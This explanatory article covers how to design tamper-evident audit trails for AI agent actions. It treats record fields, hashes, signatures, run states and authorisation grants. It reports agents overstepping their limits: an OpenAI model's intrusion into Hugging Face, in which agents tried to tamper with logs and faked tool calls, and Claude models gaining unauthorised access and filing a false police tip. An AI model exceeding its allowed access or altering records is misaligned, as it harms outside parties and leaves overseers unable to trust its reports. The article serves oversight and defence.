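# Tamper-evident audit trails for AI agent actions: what to record and how conflicting commands are ordered

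## What an audit trail of agent actions is for

An audit trail is a chronological record that an organisation keeps so that someone who was not present can later check what happened. Banks keep them for payments, and hospitals for access to patient files. An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a web browser, a database or a payment system. An audit trail for an agent covers what it did, what people told it to do and who authorised each step.

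A user can see a chatbot's wrong answer, but an agent's wrong payment can take money out of a bank account without appearing on anyone's screen. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the research agenda from a May 2026 meeting on AI safety in Singapore, treat such direct effects as the main difference between agents and earlier generative models. Their ten principles for managing agents include auditability and traceable identity, though they add that the practices behind the ten vary widely in maturity.

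### How an agent acts, and where records arise

An invented company uses an agent to pay its invoices. A supplier emails a bill for 4,200 euros, and the agent reads the email, looks up the purchase order and pays through the company's bank. Ana, who heads the accounts department, and Ben, who works in IT security, supervise the agent. Either of them may pause, resume or terminate a run, which is one bounded execution of the agent, such as one morning's batch of invoices.

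A language model only produces output such as text, so it never contacts the bank directly. The harness is the program that runs the model, executes its tool calls and usually writes the log. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described the basic loop in its notes on testing OpenAI's GPT-4o. The harness sends the model a transcript of the task and everything that has happened so far. The model's reply contains a tool call, a piece of structured text meaning, for instance, "pay this supplier 4,200 euros". No money moves until the harness extracts the tool call and sends the request to the bank. The harness then adds the request and the bank's answer to the transcript, and sends the transcript back to the model for the next step.

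A check can stop a payment after an agent proposes it and before it is executed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier (a program that sorts actions into acceptable and suspect) that looks for models trying to break out of a test environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. A proposed payment and an executed payment are therefore separate events. An auditor with only the model's output would count blocked payments as made, and the bank statement alone would not show that they had been attempted.

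Several machines each hold part of the information about an agent's actions. The model provider's servers receive the transcript and return the reply. The harness handles the proposal, the outcome of any check, the request and the answer. The bank records the payment, and the control panel through which Ana and Ben issue commands may also keep a log. Only the harness handles the whole loop, so it is the natural place to write the audit record. The drawback is that the company under audit controls the harness.

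The transcript sent to the model may have gaps, so it can't be relied on as an audit trail. METR's harness automatically shortened long tool outputs. When the transcript outgrew the amount of text the model could take in, the harness also cut out the middle, keeping the instructions, the first few actions and the most recent ones. This is a sensible way to keep a model working, but it could remove the record of a payment made halfway through a long run, which an auditor would need. The harness therefore has to save the full event elsewhere before it trims anything.

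### Debugging logs and audit trails

Most software writes a log, which developers mainly use for debugging. If a payment fails, an engineer reads the log to find out why. The people who write the log and the people who read it have the same interests. The company can delete old entries, or record one call in ten to save space, and the worst result is a slower repair.

The reader of an audit trail may have good reason to distrust whoever wrote it. That reader could be a supplier who says a payment never arrived, an insurer, or a regulator where the law requires records. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) reports that when a customer's security team asks what a vendor's agent did with the customer's data, the vendor usually sends back a paragraph about itself. The article covers a small open-source package by Brian Kuan that writes an agent's tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals to a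 file the customer can test. Kuan says of vendors who hand over their own logs that "asking them to trust you breaks the oldest rule in assurance".

Kuan has an interest in saying this, because he hopes to fund the project by selling a related service, and he says most adopters so far are engineers and security researchers trying it out. But the point is true regardless of who makes it, because in an ordinary log file, a line the harness wrote at the time of the payment looks the same as one somebody typed in a month later.

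### Four properties

A distrustful reader needs four things from the trail, and it is easy to get one of them and assume the rest. Integrity means nobody has altered a record since the harness wrote it. It fails if someone in the accounts department changes 4,200 to 2,400. Completeness means every event that should be in the trail is in it. It fails if the payment has no record. Order means the trail lists events in the sequence in which they took effect. If Ana's pause reached the harness after the payment went out, but the trail puts it before, the agent appears to have ignored her. Attribution means each record identifies who acted and on whose authority. If Ana and Ben both deny resuming the run, a record that identifies the person only as "a supervisor" can't show which of them did it.

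A trail can have some of these properties without the others. An intact trail can still lack the one payment that matters, a gap that Zorz stresses in his account of halo-record. A trail can also contain every event, unaltered and in the right order, but record them all under a single shared login, so it doesn't show who performed each action.

### Two incidents from July 2026

Between 9 and 13 July 2026, an autonomous agent broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a full log of the attacker's actions, with more than 17,000 recorded events. The company's later technical timeline, whose summary is quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), describes the record more cautiously, as about 17,600 actions that the investigators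 "were able to recover". While fighting off the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agent's logs from a third-party server that the agent had taken over and used as a base. The investigators then matched those logs against Hugging Face's own platform records.

So 17,600 is a minimum. The investigators also relied on luck more than any company would want to, because the most detailed record of the attack was on a machine the attacker had been using. The attacker may also have reasons to alter records. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, found in an investigation summarised by Greenblatt (2026) that agents in the incident tried to tamper with logs.

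The number of actions made the attack hard to reconstruct. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company's explanation that rebuilding the sequence by hand was impractical, and that thousands of failed attempts hid the path that worked. Zorz calculates that a person reading one action per minute would need twelve days without sleep to read them all. Hugging Face used AI models to rebuild the sequence and finished in hours. A trail of agent actions therefore has to be in a form that programs can search. It should also include the failed attempts, because an investigator needs them to see which attempt succeeded.

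On 16 July, Hugging Face had recorded thousands of events from the attack but did not know which model was behind them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the models were OpenAI's own, running in internal cybersecurity evaluations. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI discovered that it was responsible for the attack when, after an internal investigation, it contacted Hugging Face to ask for credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been.

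In a much smaller incident on 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted false information about a real case through a Philadelphia police website for tips about unsolved murders. Its job was to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, after another nine days. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

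The website and Anthropic both had records of the event all along. Once the police knew what to look for, they found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). The model had left the optional name and contact fields blank, so a reader of the tip had nobody to follow up with. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic could judge from its transcript, months later, that the model seemed to be producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone. The instructions had also survived, and they forbade logging in and sharing personal information but not submitting forms. The instructions matter as much as the action when judging whether an agent disobeyed.

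No person or program was looking at the transcript in July. Good records do little to solve that problem, and even a deliberate search can miss things. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. That search missed another set of transcripts with internet access, which included a fourth incident. The set came to light in August while staff were collecting material to share with METR. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. All the evidence for the fourth incident had been in storage since January. Complete records of individual runs are of little use to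 an operator without a reliable list of its runs and what each could reach.

### Fingerprints, signatures and states

The rest of the subject relies mostly on three ideas from computing. The simplest is the hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short string of fixed length, often called a fingerprint. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, but changing 4,200 to 4,201 gives a new one with no visible relation to the old. With a well-designed function, nobody knows a practical way to construct different data with a matching fingerprint. An auditor who notes the fingerprint of a payment record on Monday can recompute it on Friday, and if the two match, the record is the same. Because the calculation involves no secret, anyone who alters the record can also compute a fingerprint for the altered version. The check therefore works only if the auditor has kept Monday's fingerprint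 out of the company's reach.

A digital signature uses two linked keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to make signatures, and anyone can check them with the public key. If Ana signs the command "pause this run", Ben, the bank or a court can confirm that the holder of her private key signed exactly that command. This doesn't prove that Ana signed it, since a thief with her private key could produce an equally valid signature. A signature also doesn't prove that the content is true, because a harness can sign a false record as easily as a true one.

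Logs that sellers call "immutable" are usually only tamper-evident, meaning that people can detect an alteration afterwards but nothing prevents it. Zorz's article has a heading about a log that the vendor "cannot edit", yet the file sits inside the vendor's own product and the vendor can edit it. Each record contains the fingerprint of the one before, so after an edit every later fingerprint fails to match, and a customer who runs the check will see that. The vendor could rebuild all the later fingerprints, so somebody outside has to hold an earlier one for comparison. Storage that blocks overwriting makes cheating harder, but the reader then has to trust whoever administers the storage. A failed check shows that something changed, but the original figure may be gone unless another copy exists.

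The last idea is the state machine, which describes something as a fixed list of states, with rules for which event moves it from one to another. A run of the invoice agent can be running, paused or terminated. A pause command moves it from running to paused, and a resume command moves it back. A terminate command moves it from either state to terminated, and no command can change its state after that. Resuming a run that is already running does nothing. Given the starting state and the commands in order, an auditor can work out the state of the run at any moment without relying on the company's account.

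Suppose the agent is running and about to make the 4,200-euro payment. Ana presses pause because she has noticed that the supplier's bank details changed last week. At almost the same moment Ben, whose screen still shows a pause from earlier that morning, presses resume. If Ana's command takes effect first, Ben's undoes it and the agent pays. If Ben's takes effect first, it changes nothing, and Ana's pause then stops the payment. Even if the trail contains both commands, unaltered and correctly signed, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent was entitled to pay without knowing which took effect first.

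## The fields of a minimum event record

An event record is a structured entry in the trail that describes one action, decision, command or change of state. The easiest way to decide what belongs in it is to imagine investigating a complaint. The supplier writes in December that the 4,200 euros never arrived, and the company hires an investigator who has never seen the invoice agent at work. She will want to know who acted, what they did, which account the money went to, when it left, which rule allowed the payment, why the agent decided to pay, how the bank responded, and what changed in the company's books.

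An ordinary log might contain only the line "09:14, invoice agent, payment tool, success". This roughly identifies who acted and when, but it only partly records what happened, because it omits the amount and the recipient. The harness would have written the same line for a payment to a fraudster who had emailed the company a new account number in the supplier's name.

### What existing standards and proposals require

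Lists of what an audit record should contain predate AI agents. Control AU-3 in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US standards agency NIST, lists six items: the type of event, when it occurred, where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and who or what was involved. Requirement 10.2 of PCI DSS, the security standard for businesses that handle payment cards, has a very similar list.

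Three newer proposals deal with agents specifically. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for agents to prove their identity and obtain permissions. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, has adopted the text under the name AI Identity Management System (AIMS). Its section 11 requires each audit event to record seven items, which Munoz (2026) lists in *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions*. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a complete log format with twelve mandatory fields. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a research prototype whose records have eight fields.

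AIMS and the texts by Munoz and Sharif are Internet-Drafts, which are works in progress that anyone can submit. A draft expires after six months unless someone replaces it, and nobody has to follow it. Sharif's version dates from August 2026 and already differs a good deal from the previous one.

The table compares the five lists on three things that the supplier's complaint, or a dispute between Ana and Ben, would turn on.

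| List | What a record must contain | The action's arguments | State before and after | Reason for a human override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, control AU-3 | Type of event, time, place, source, outcome, identities | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| PCI DSS, requirement 10.2 | User, type of event, time, success or failure, origin, data or component affected | Not required | Not required | Not required |
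| AIMS, section 11 (Internet-Draft, work in progress) | Agent; person or system it acts for; resource or tool; action requested and decision; time and correlation identifier; risk state; revocations or remedies and their cause | Not required | Not required | Only the cause of a revocation or remedy |
| Sharif's Agent Audit Trail (Internet-Draft, work in progress) | Identifiers of record, run and agent; agent version; time; type of action; details; outcome; trust level; identifier and fingerprint of the previous record; whether written before or after the action | Fingerprint only | Optional | Optional |
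| Agent Flight Recorder, by Bindschaedler and colleagues (research prototype) | Proposed action; policy check; human approval; executed action; effects; sources and environment; code versions; delegation | Exact values | A difference, as one kind of effect | Not listed |

No list makes all three mandatory. The two older lists are short because they had to fit every kind of computer system. NIST acknowledges elsewhere in its catalogue that the name of a command may not be enough, and an add-on control calls for reviewers to analyse the full text of administrators' commands, including parameters. An agent with access to a bank account should get at least as much scrutiny as an administrator.

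Each item in an event record needs its own field, rather than being part of a sentence. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in artificial logs and searched for them. A text search for one particular safety check returned 79 matches, only one of which was correct, while a search on the corresponding field returned only the correct one. They wrote the failures and queries themselves and compared against a plain log, so a mature logging product would probably do better than 1 in 79. But the gap has a general cause, which is that words like "policy" appear throughout an agent's log.

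### The arguments that set the effect

An argument is a value that the model puts into a tool call, such as an amount or an account number. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, criticise the AIMS list because it covers the action an agent requested but not the arguments that determine its effect. In their constructed example, a firm's document agent sends two emails with attachments. A person approved the first email for its specific recipient and file. The second goes to a press address without permission. Both calls use the "send_email" tool, so a log of tool names alone would not distinguish them.

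Zhao and colleagues also prove that this gap makes some claims impossible to verify. Suppose the company's rule is that Ana approves the amount and the account of every payment, but the independent record of her approvals leaves out the account number. The records would then be the same whether Ana approved the account that received the money or a different one. Any method of checking them would give the same answer in both cases, and "the company kept its rule" would be wrong in the second. The auditor can only report that the records are insufficient to determine whether the company kept its rule.

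The record needs only the arguments that change what happens to the money, such as the account, amount, currency and invoice number. It can omit settings such as how many seconds the harness waits for an answer. For something long, such as an attachment, a fingerprint is enough as long as the company keeps the file.

Sharif goes much further and allows only a fingerprint of all the arguments together. A company that wants the actual values has to store them in a separate system. This is meant to protect privacy, but it can seriously hinder the investigation of a payment. If the separate store is gone, an investigator can only guess where the money went and test each guess against the fingerprint. The fingerprint also protects privacy less than it appears to, because somebody with the company's supplier list could compute fingerprints for each known account and each plausible amount until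 one matched.

Bindschaedler and colleagues have a better compromise. They encrypt the exact arguments and store them apart from the main record, which holds a fingerprint of them. The company can then give an auditor the key to one event's arguments without revealing the rest.

The fields also include the action both as the model proposed it and as the harness sent it. These may differ because ordinary code between the two steps may fill in a default or convert a currency. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, counts a mismatch between the approved and the executed action among the threats an audit record should expose. The mismatch would not be visible in a trail that contained only the model's proposal.

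### Policy, verdict and outcome

Suppose the company lets the agent pay invoices of up to 5,000 euros without asking anyone. The agent pays an invoice for 4,200 on Monday, and on Tuesday Ana lowers the limit to 3,000. An investigator who reads only the current policy in December will wrongly conclude that the payment broke the rules. The record therefore needs to include the version of the policy in force at the time, and the company needs to keep the text of old versions so that investigators can look them up.

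The record also needs the check's verdict: allow, deny, or escalate to a human. Bindschaedler and colleagues record each check that ran, its verdict and the policy version. NIST mentions the rules invoked only as extra information an organisation might add, and a reference to the policy is optional in Sharif's format.

Verdict and outcome are easy to confuse, and Sharif's draft records both in a single outcome field. The field's meaning depends on when the harness wrote the record. "Success" means that a check allowed the action if the record was written before it, and that the action worked if the record was written afterwards. If the bank's system is down on Monday, the trail could contain a "success" for a payment that never left. A program that adds up successful payments would have to check a second field to exclude it. Separate fields for verdict and outcome avoid this problem.

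The outcome field also needs an "unknown" value. If the connection drops after the harness sends the request, the harness can't tell whether the bank paid. Sharif's values include "timeout", which records that no reply arrived in time but not whether the money moved. An agent that treats a timeout as a failure and tries again may pay the supplier twice. "Unknown" is accurate until someone checks with the bank, and a later record can then give the answer.

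For a successful payment, the outcome should include the bank's transaction number. More generally, Bindschaedler and colleagues want the record to contain what the outside system returned, not the agent's interpretation of it. An agent can misread an error page as a confirmation, but it is unlikely to invent a transaction number that the bank recognises.

### What changed

An event record needs the run's previous state and its new one, because an investigator can't tell from "pause: accepted" alone what the command did. If the run was already paused, the command changed nothing. If the run had terminated, the software should have refused the command, and the record is evidence of a fault.

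The record should also include a version number for the state, which goes up by one at each change. The invoice run starts the morning at version 1, an early pause makes it version 2, and a resume makes it version 3. If the control panel attaches the version on the user's screen to each command, Ben's mistaken resume carries version 2, and a reader can see that he acted on old information. A jump from version 3 to version 5 also shows that a change is missing from the trail. None of the five lists in the table includes a version number, although it takes only a few bytes.

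In Sharif's draft, the fields for the previous and new states are optional and apply only to events in the life of a run, such as starting and pausing. The draft lists no separate event for termination. A run that Ben terminated and a run that finished its work would both be recorded as the end of a session, and only the trigger field, which is also optional, could distinguish them.

Actions also change things outside the run. After the payment, the purchase order goes from open to paid in the company's accounts, and the record can include both values. The company can't see the bank's ledger, so it has to rely on the bank's response for any change there.

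### Which software was running, and which component wrote the record

An agent's software can change substantially from one month to the next while its name stays the same. To find out whether a fault was in the model, the instructions or a tool, an investigator needs the version of each. Zhao and colleagues apply this to checking whether a deployed agent is the one its operator documented, which requires the model's identifier, the versions of the accompanying tool descriptions, and the versions of controls such as the approval step.

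Sharif makes the agent's version mandatory and the model's identifier optional. For a payment agent it should be the reverse, since changing the model may alter the agent's behaviour more than a small update to the surrounding code. The record should use the exact identifier the provider reports, because a label such as "latest" can refer to different models in October and November.

The record needs a fingerprint of the prompts (the instructions the model receives), with a copy saved elsewhere. Without the prompts, nobody could have judged whether Claude disobeyed in the Philadelphia case. The full configuration only needs to be saved once per run, and each later record can refer to it by short identifiers. Sharif recommends that the first record of a run include a fingerprint of the configuration and a list of the tools the agent may use.

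The investigator also has to know what the agent had read. Bindschaedler and colleagues include a field that lists the documents and earlier tool results that fed into an action, with a fingerprint for each document. If a forged email supplied the new account number, the investigator can use this field to find that email.

The last of these details is the component that wrote the record. In the example from Zhao and colleagues, the agent's own chat interface logged that a user clicked to confirm the second email, but the server that issues permissions had no record of an approval. A reader who saw only "approved", without knowing which system wrote it, would reach the wrong verdict.

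Naming the writer also matters because an agent may fake records, and a record that an agent could have written itself is weak evidence about that agent. Brömme reports that, besides the attempts to tamper with logs in the Hugging Face incident, investigators found a few successful demonstrations of faked tool calls.

Sharif lets an agent with little or no verified identity write its own records, and recommends a separate component, such as a gateway, for other agents. The company under audit will often run both the agent and the gateway, so the draft goes too far in saying that such a component has no incentive to leave anything out. Naming the writer in the record lets the reader ask who controls it, but doesn't make the writer independent.

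### The reason field

The hardest question for an investigator to answer is why an action was taken, because the answer is somebody's account of their own motives. A record can hold the reason as a code from a fixed list, a sentence in free text, or a model's written reasoning about what to do.

Programs can easily count and search for codes. Sharif's draft defines nine for refused actions, including one for an agent without the necessary permission and one for a payee under sanctions, and companies can add their own. But no list will cover every case, and a supervisor in a hurry may pick the first code on it. Free text can record Ana's actual concern, that the supplier's bank details changed last week. But Ben would have worded it differently, and either of them might include personal details. NIST warns that extra material in audit records can mislead readers, make the information they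 need harder to find and put people's privacy at risk.

For a human command, a short reason code and one sentence of explanation seem about right. An emergency pause should still work if both are blank, since money may leave while Ana types. She can add the reason a minute later in a separate record.

Sharif's optional entry for a human override also includes the action the agent would otherwise have taken, which is useful because it shows what Ana prevented. Bindschaedler and colleagues list no reason, but they keep the text the software showed the approver. That text matters because if Ana's screen asked only "Pay invoice 7731?", her click is poor evidence that she accepted a new account number.

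Logging the model's reasoning is more contentious. Many models write out intermediate steps before they act, and these can show how the agent divided up the task, which plans it rejected, and which sentence in a document changed what it did. If an email led the agent to use a different account, the reasoning may be the quickest way to find out.

Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately record an agent's proposed action without its reasoning. The form of the reasoning varies between providers and model versions, so it makes an unstable record. Reasoning also raises privacy and intellectual property questions, and some providers' contracts may forbid customers to log it.

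The agent's stated reasoning may also not be the real cause of its action. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, slipped hints about the answer into test questions. In cases where a model had evidently used the hint, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. These percentages won't carry over to a current agent that pays invoices, because the models are old, the test was multiple-choice, and a model may have more need to write things down when a task takes many steps. But the agent may still have acted on the forged email even if its reasoning doesn't mention it.

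The company should treat the model's reasoning as a lead to check. Where the contract allows, it can store the reasoning text separately, with tighter access, and put the text's fingerprint in the event record. The record should identify the model as the source of the explanation, so that later readers don't take it as an established cause. The list of documents the agent had read is better evidence about the email, because it doesn't depend on what the model mentioned.

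### Recording before and after the action

An approval recorded after a payment doesn't prove that a policy check took place. If the approval for the 09:14 payment was recorded at 09:15, the check may have happened, or the software may have filled in the approval after the payment without any check.

If an approval was recorded before the payment, it can't have been fitted to the result, because whoever wrote the record didn't yet know how the payment would turn out. For refusals, Sharif requires the record to exist before the action would have run, arguing that a refusal logged afterwards is no evidence that anything was stopped. For AI systems that count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, the draft requires a record before any action that moves money, changes something outside the system or delegates work to another agent, and a second record of the outcome.

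Writing a record before sending the request also protects against a crash. If the harness writes only after the bank responds, and crashes while waiting, the company has a payment and no record of it. If the harness wrote a record first, the investigator finds a request with no outcome and knows to ask the bank. The harness must therefore write the record, wait for the storage to confirm it, send the request, and then write the outcome, in that order.

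The harness needs a rule for what to do when it cannot write to the log. NIST lets organisations choose between shutting down, running with reduced functions and continuing after an alert. For payments, refusing to send is safer, although some invoices will be paid late when the log is full.

A record made before an action is only as useful as its link to that action. In Munoz's design, the signed record of the decision includes a fingerprint of the request's contents. If someone changes one digit of an account number in the request between approval and sending, the request no longer matches the fingerprint. Munoz works for Keel API, the company behind the record format, so this is a vendor's proposal, but the method is sound.

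Sharif's own example is weaker on this point. The approval that precedes a payment of 500 pounds contains the amount and a reference to the policy, but nothing that identifies the payee. The fingerprint of the payment's arguments appears only in the record made after the payment. An auditor could confirm that a check approved a payment of 500 pounds, but not that it approved this particular payment.

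The example has another flaw. Its record of a sanctions check is labeled as written before the action, but it includes the check's duration, 145 milliseconds, which could not be known until the check had finished. This is surely a slip, but it shows that the label is only a value the company's software enters in a field. The draft forbids false labels, but a reader who has only the file often cannot detect one.

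A distrustful reader will be convinced only if someone else holds some trace of the prior record before the money moves. The record's fingerprint could go in the payment's reference text, which would give the bank proof that the record existed when the request arrived. Munoz similarly suggests that the agent's access token carry the approval's identifier. An identifier is easier to handle than a fingerprint, but it wouldn't reveal whether the approval's contents had later been changed, as a fingerprint would.

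Writing two records per payment adds little time or storage. Sharif estimates that each signed record takes about 2 milliseconds, and that an agent writing 10,000 records a day produces between 3.6 and 7.2 gigabytes a year.

### A recommended minimum, with two sample records

The records below combine these choices. In this version of the morning, the payment goes through and Ana's pause arrives about two seconds too late. The harness wrote record 411 before it contacted the bank and record 412 after the bank answered. Both contain the same action, arguments and policy verdict, but only 412 includes the outcome. The fingerprints are shortened here. The amount is stored as text rather than a number because programs write decimals differently, and any difference would change the fingerprint.

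```json
{
  "run_id": "run-1116-am",
  "sequence": 412,
  "written_at": "2026-11-16T09:14:08.306Z",
  "written_by": "harness/5.2",
  "phase": "after",
  "before_record": 411,
  "actor": {"agent": "invoice-agent", "for": "accounts-dept", "grant": "g-2087"},
  "task_id": "invoice-7731",
  "action": "bank.pay",
  "arguments": {
    "payee": "Example Paper Ltd",
    "account": "FR00-EXAMPLE-4471",
    "amount": "4200.00",
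    "currency": "EUR",
    "invoice": "7731"
  },
  "inputs": [
    {"id": "email-20931", "sha256": "e7a0...3c"},
    {"id": "purchase-order-5518", "sha256": "42d9...b1"}
  ],
  "configuration": {
    "model": "example-model-2026-10-02",
    "prompt_sha256": "51d0...7a",
    "tools_sha256": "c83e...19"
  },
  "policy": {"id": "payments", "version": 12, "verdict": "allow"},
  "reason": {
    "source": "model",
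    "code": "INVOICE_DUE",
    "text": null,
    "reasoning_sha256": "07bf...d4"
  },
  "outcome": {"status": "success", "external_ref": "BANK-88120347"},
  "run_version": 3,
  "change": {
    "object": "purchase-order-5518",
    "from": "open",
    "to": "paid",
    "version": 2
  },
  "prev_hash": "9c41...e2"
}
```

The run controller, which keeps the state of each run, wrote the record of the pause. It changes the state and writes the record in a single step, so there is no separate record from before the change. Fields that don't apply contain "null" so that a program can distinguish them from fields that somebody forgot.

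```json
{
  "run_id": "run-1116-am",
  "sequence": 413,
  "written_at": "2026-11-16T09:14:10.027Z",
  "written_by": "run-controller/1.8",
  "phase": "concurrent",
  "before_record": null,
  "actor": {"user": "ana", "role": "supervisor", "grant": "g-1954"},
  "task_id": "invoice-7731",
  "action": "run.pause",
  "arguments": {"version_on_screen": 3},
  "inputs": null,
  "configuration": null,
  "policy": {"id": "run-control", "version": 4, "verdict": "allow"},
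  "reason": {
    "source": "supervisor",
    "code": "SUSPECTED_FRAUD",
    "text": "Supplier's bank details changed last week. Phoning to check.",
    "reasoning_sha256": null
  },
  "outcome": {"status": "success", "external_ref": null},
  "run_version": 3,
  "change": {
    "object": "run-1116-am",
    "from": "running",
    "to": "paused",
    "version": 4
  },
  "prev_hash": "b60f...58"
}
```

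Each field is there because the investigator would miss it.

| Field | What she would lose without it |
|---|---|
| run_id | Which morning's batch the event belongs to |
| sequence | The event's place in the run, and any sign that record 411 has gone |
| written_at | When the money left, to within a second, and how late Ana's pause was |
| written_by | Whether the party under audit, or the agent itself, could have made the record up |
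| phase | Whether the record claims to come from before or after the action |
| before_record | The link from the payment to the approval that preceded it |
| actor | Who acted, for whom, and under which permission |
| task_id | A quick way to find everything else that concerns invoice 7731 |
| action | Whether the agent paid the supplier or merely looked up a balance |
| arguments | Which account received the money, and how much; for the pause, whether Ana's screen was up to date |
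| inputs | The email that supplied the account number |
| configuration | Which model, instructions and tools to test when looking for the fault |
| policy | Whether Monday's rules allowed the payment, whatever Tuesday's rules were |
| reason | Why Ana stepped in, and what the model gave as its grounds for paying |
| outcome | Whether the bank paid, and the number to quote when asking it |
| run_version | Whether the agent was entitled to act at that moment |
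| change | What the event altered, as opposed to what somebody asked for |
| prev_hash | The means of detecting a later edit to the record before |

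## Identifying the actor, the authority and related actions

Most business software logs one "user" for each action, because the person who logged in is normally the person who decided to act. When an agent acts, one name is ambiguous. If the log of the 4,200-euro payment contains only "ana", an investigator can't tell whether Ana paid the invoice herself, asked the agent to pay it, or merely owns the account the agent uses. If it contains only "invoice-agent", the investigator can't tell whose authority the agent was using.

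A record therefore has to separate the agent instance that acted, the person or service it acted for, any supervisor who intervened, and the component that enforced the decision. The instance matters because the company may run five copies of the invoice agent at once, all with the same name and version, and perhaps only one of them read the forged email. The supervisor needs a separate field because Ben may pause a run that is working for Ana. A single field would either attribute the pause to Ana or omit that the run was hers. The enforcing component is the program that allowed or blocked the action. If a payment failed, the investigator will want to know whether the company's harness or the bank stopped it, since the company controls only the harness.

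Existing login technology covers part of this. OAuth is the protocol behind most screens that ask whether an app may access your account. An authorisation server issues the app an access token, which the app presents to the service it needs to access. In AIMS, the framework by Kasselman and colleagues, the token's "client_id" field identifies the agent, and its "sub" field (for subject) identifies the person or system the agent acts for. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, argues that this isn't enough, because a client_id identifies a registered piece of software and a company may run dozens of agents under one registration. His draft identifies the actor with an existing OAuth field, "act", and adds a label for the type of actor, such as "user", "service" or "ai_agent".

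These fields are only as reliable as the program that fills them in. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway on a separate machine that checks an agent's tool calls and never accepts the agent software's claim about which user is active. Each message from a user carries a code computed with that user's secret key, and each tool call must include the identifier of the latest verified message. This stops an agent from attributing Ben's request to Ana, but it doesn't show that Ana wanted the payment. If she asks the agent to process invoices and one is forged, the gateway will still correctly record that the agent was working for her.

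### Shared accounts and service credentials

Even a careful internal record is hard to confirm if all of a company's agents use the same login for outside services. If the invoice agent, a payroll agent and a nightly script all connect to the bank with one API key (a long password for programs), the bank's log shows the same key for every payment. Kasselman and colleagues advise against such keys for agents because they carry no identity, usually last a long time and work for anyone who obtains them.

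Carleton (2026), in *Workload Authorization Grant*, explains why companies share credentials anyway. Employees create agents as the work requires, perhaps one for each chat channel or code repository. The employee who creates an agent usually isn't allowed to set up credentials at the outside services the agent will use, so all the agents share the one credential that exists.

In Carleton's proposal, the platform that hosts the agents signs a short-lived statement identifying each one. An outside service decides once whether to trust the platform, then accepts new agents from it without registering them. Renaming an agent doesn't change its identifier, and the platform never gives that identifier to another agent. If it did, an investigator could blame this year's payroll agent for something last year's invoice agent did. Two platforms might still choose the same identifier, so audit records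 also need to include the issuer.

Carleton, who works at Anthropic, presents the draft as exploratory. Its section on attribution is still a placeholder, and the draft covers only agents that act on their own behalf. Until something like it is in use, the harness can at least record which agent used the shared key. That record helps the company's engineers, but the bank cannot verify it.

### Grants and confirmations

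Record 412 includes a grant, g-2087, because the agent's name doesn't show that it was allowed to pay. A grant is a permission that an authorisation server issues for stated actions. The event record needs to identify the grant and the server that issued it, so that an auditor can look up who approved the grant, what it covered and when it expired. An access token's identifier or fingerprint is enough, and the record shouldn't contain the token itself because a thief who read the log might be able to use it.

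Permissions also change during a run. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a separate record for every change, containing the old permissions, the new ones and what triggered the change. An auditor who reads these records in order can work out what the agent was allowed to do at any moment.

Many agents ask for permission in their own chat window, with a question such as "Pay 4,200 euros to Example Paper?" A click on "yes" is a confirmation, which is weaker evidence than a grant. AIMS states that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and requires the software to tie each one to a grant from the authorisation server. The bank never sees the click. The agent's own software displays the question and logs the answer, so a fault or an intruder there could log a click that nobody made.

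A grant can be too broad to settle a dispute. If Ana's grant allows "payments to suppliers", it may cover a payment to the fraudster's account as well as one to the real supplier's. In *Assembly Required*, Lombardo, who co-wrote AIMS, identifies mid-run approval as a gap in existing standards. In the existing protocol, the agent's side has to start the approval process, but often only the bank knows that a particular payment needs approval.

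In *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge*, Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues (2026) try to fill the gap by letting the bank start the approval process. When the agent requests a payment, the bank initially declines and returns a signed description of the payment, including the amount, the payee and a transaction identifier. The agent must pass this description on unchanged. The authorisation server checks the bank's signature and asks Ana to approve the payment. The details she sees should come from the bank's description, because a deceived agent might describe the payment wrongly. If she agrees, the server issues a token for that payment alone, and the bank compares the token with the request before it pays. For payments, the draft recommends that the bank accept each token only once.

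This is a good design for an audit trail because the bank and the authorisation server each hold evidence of the same approval. But the draft's worked example, a payment of 5,000 pounds, identifies the payee only by name. If a company copied it, an approval to pay "Example Ltd" would also cover any account a fraudster opened under that name, so the approved details have to include the account number.

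### Two emails, with and without a grant

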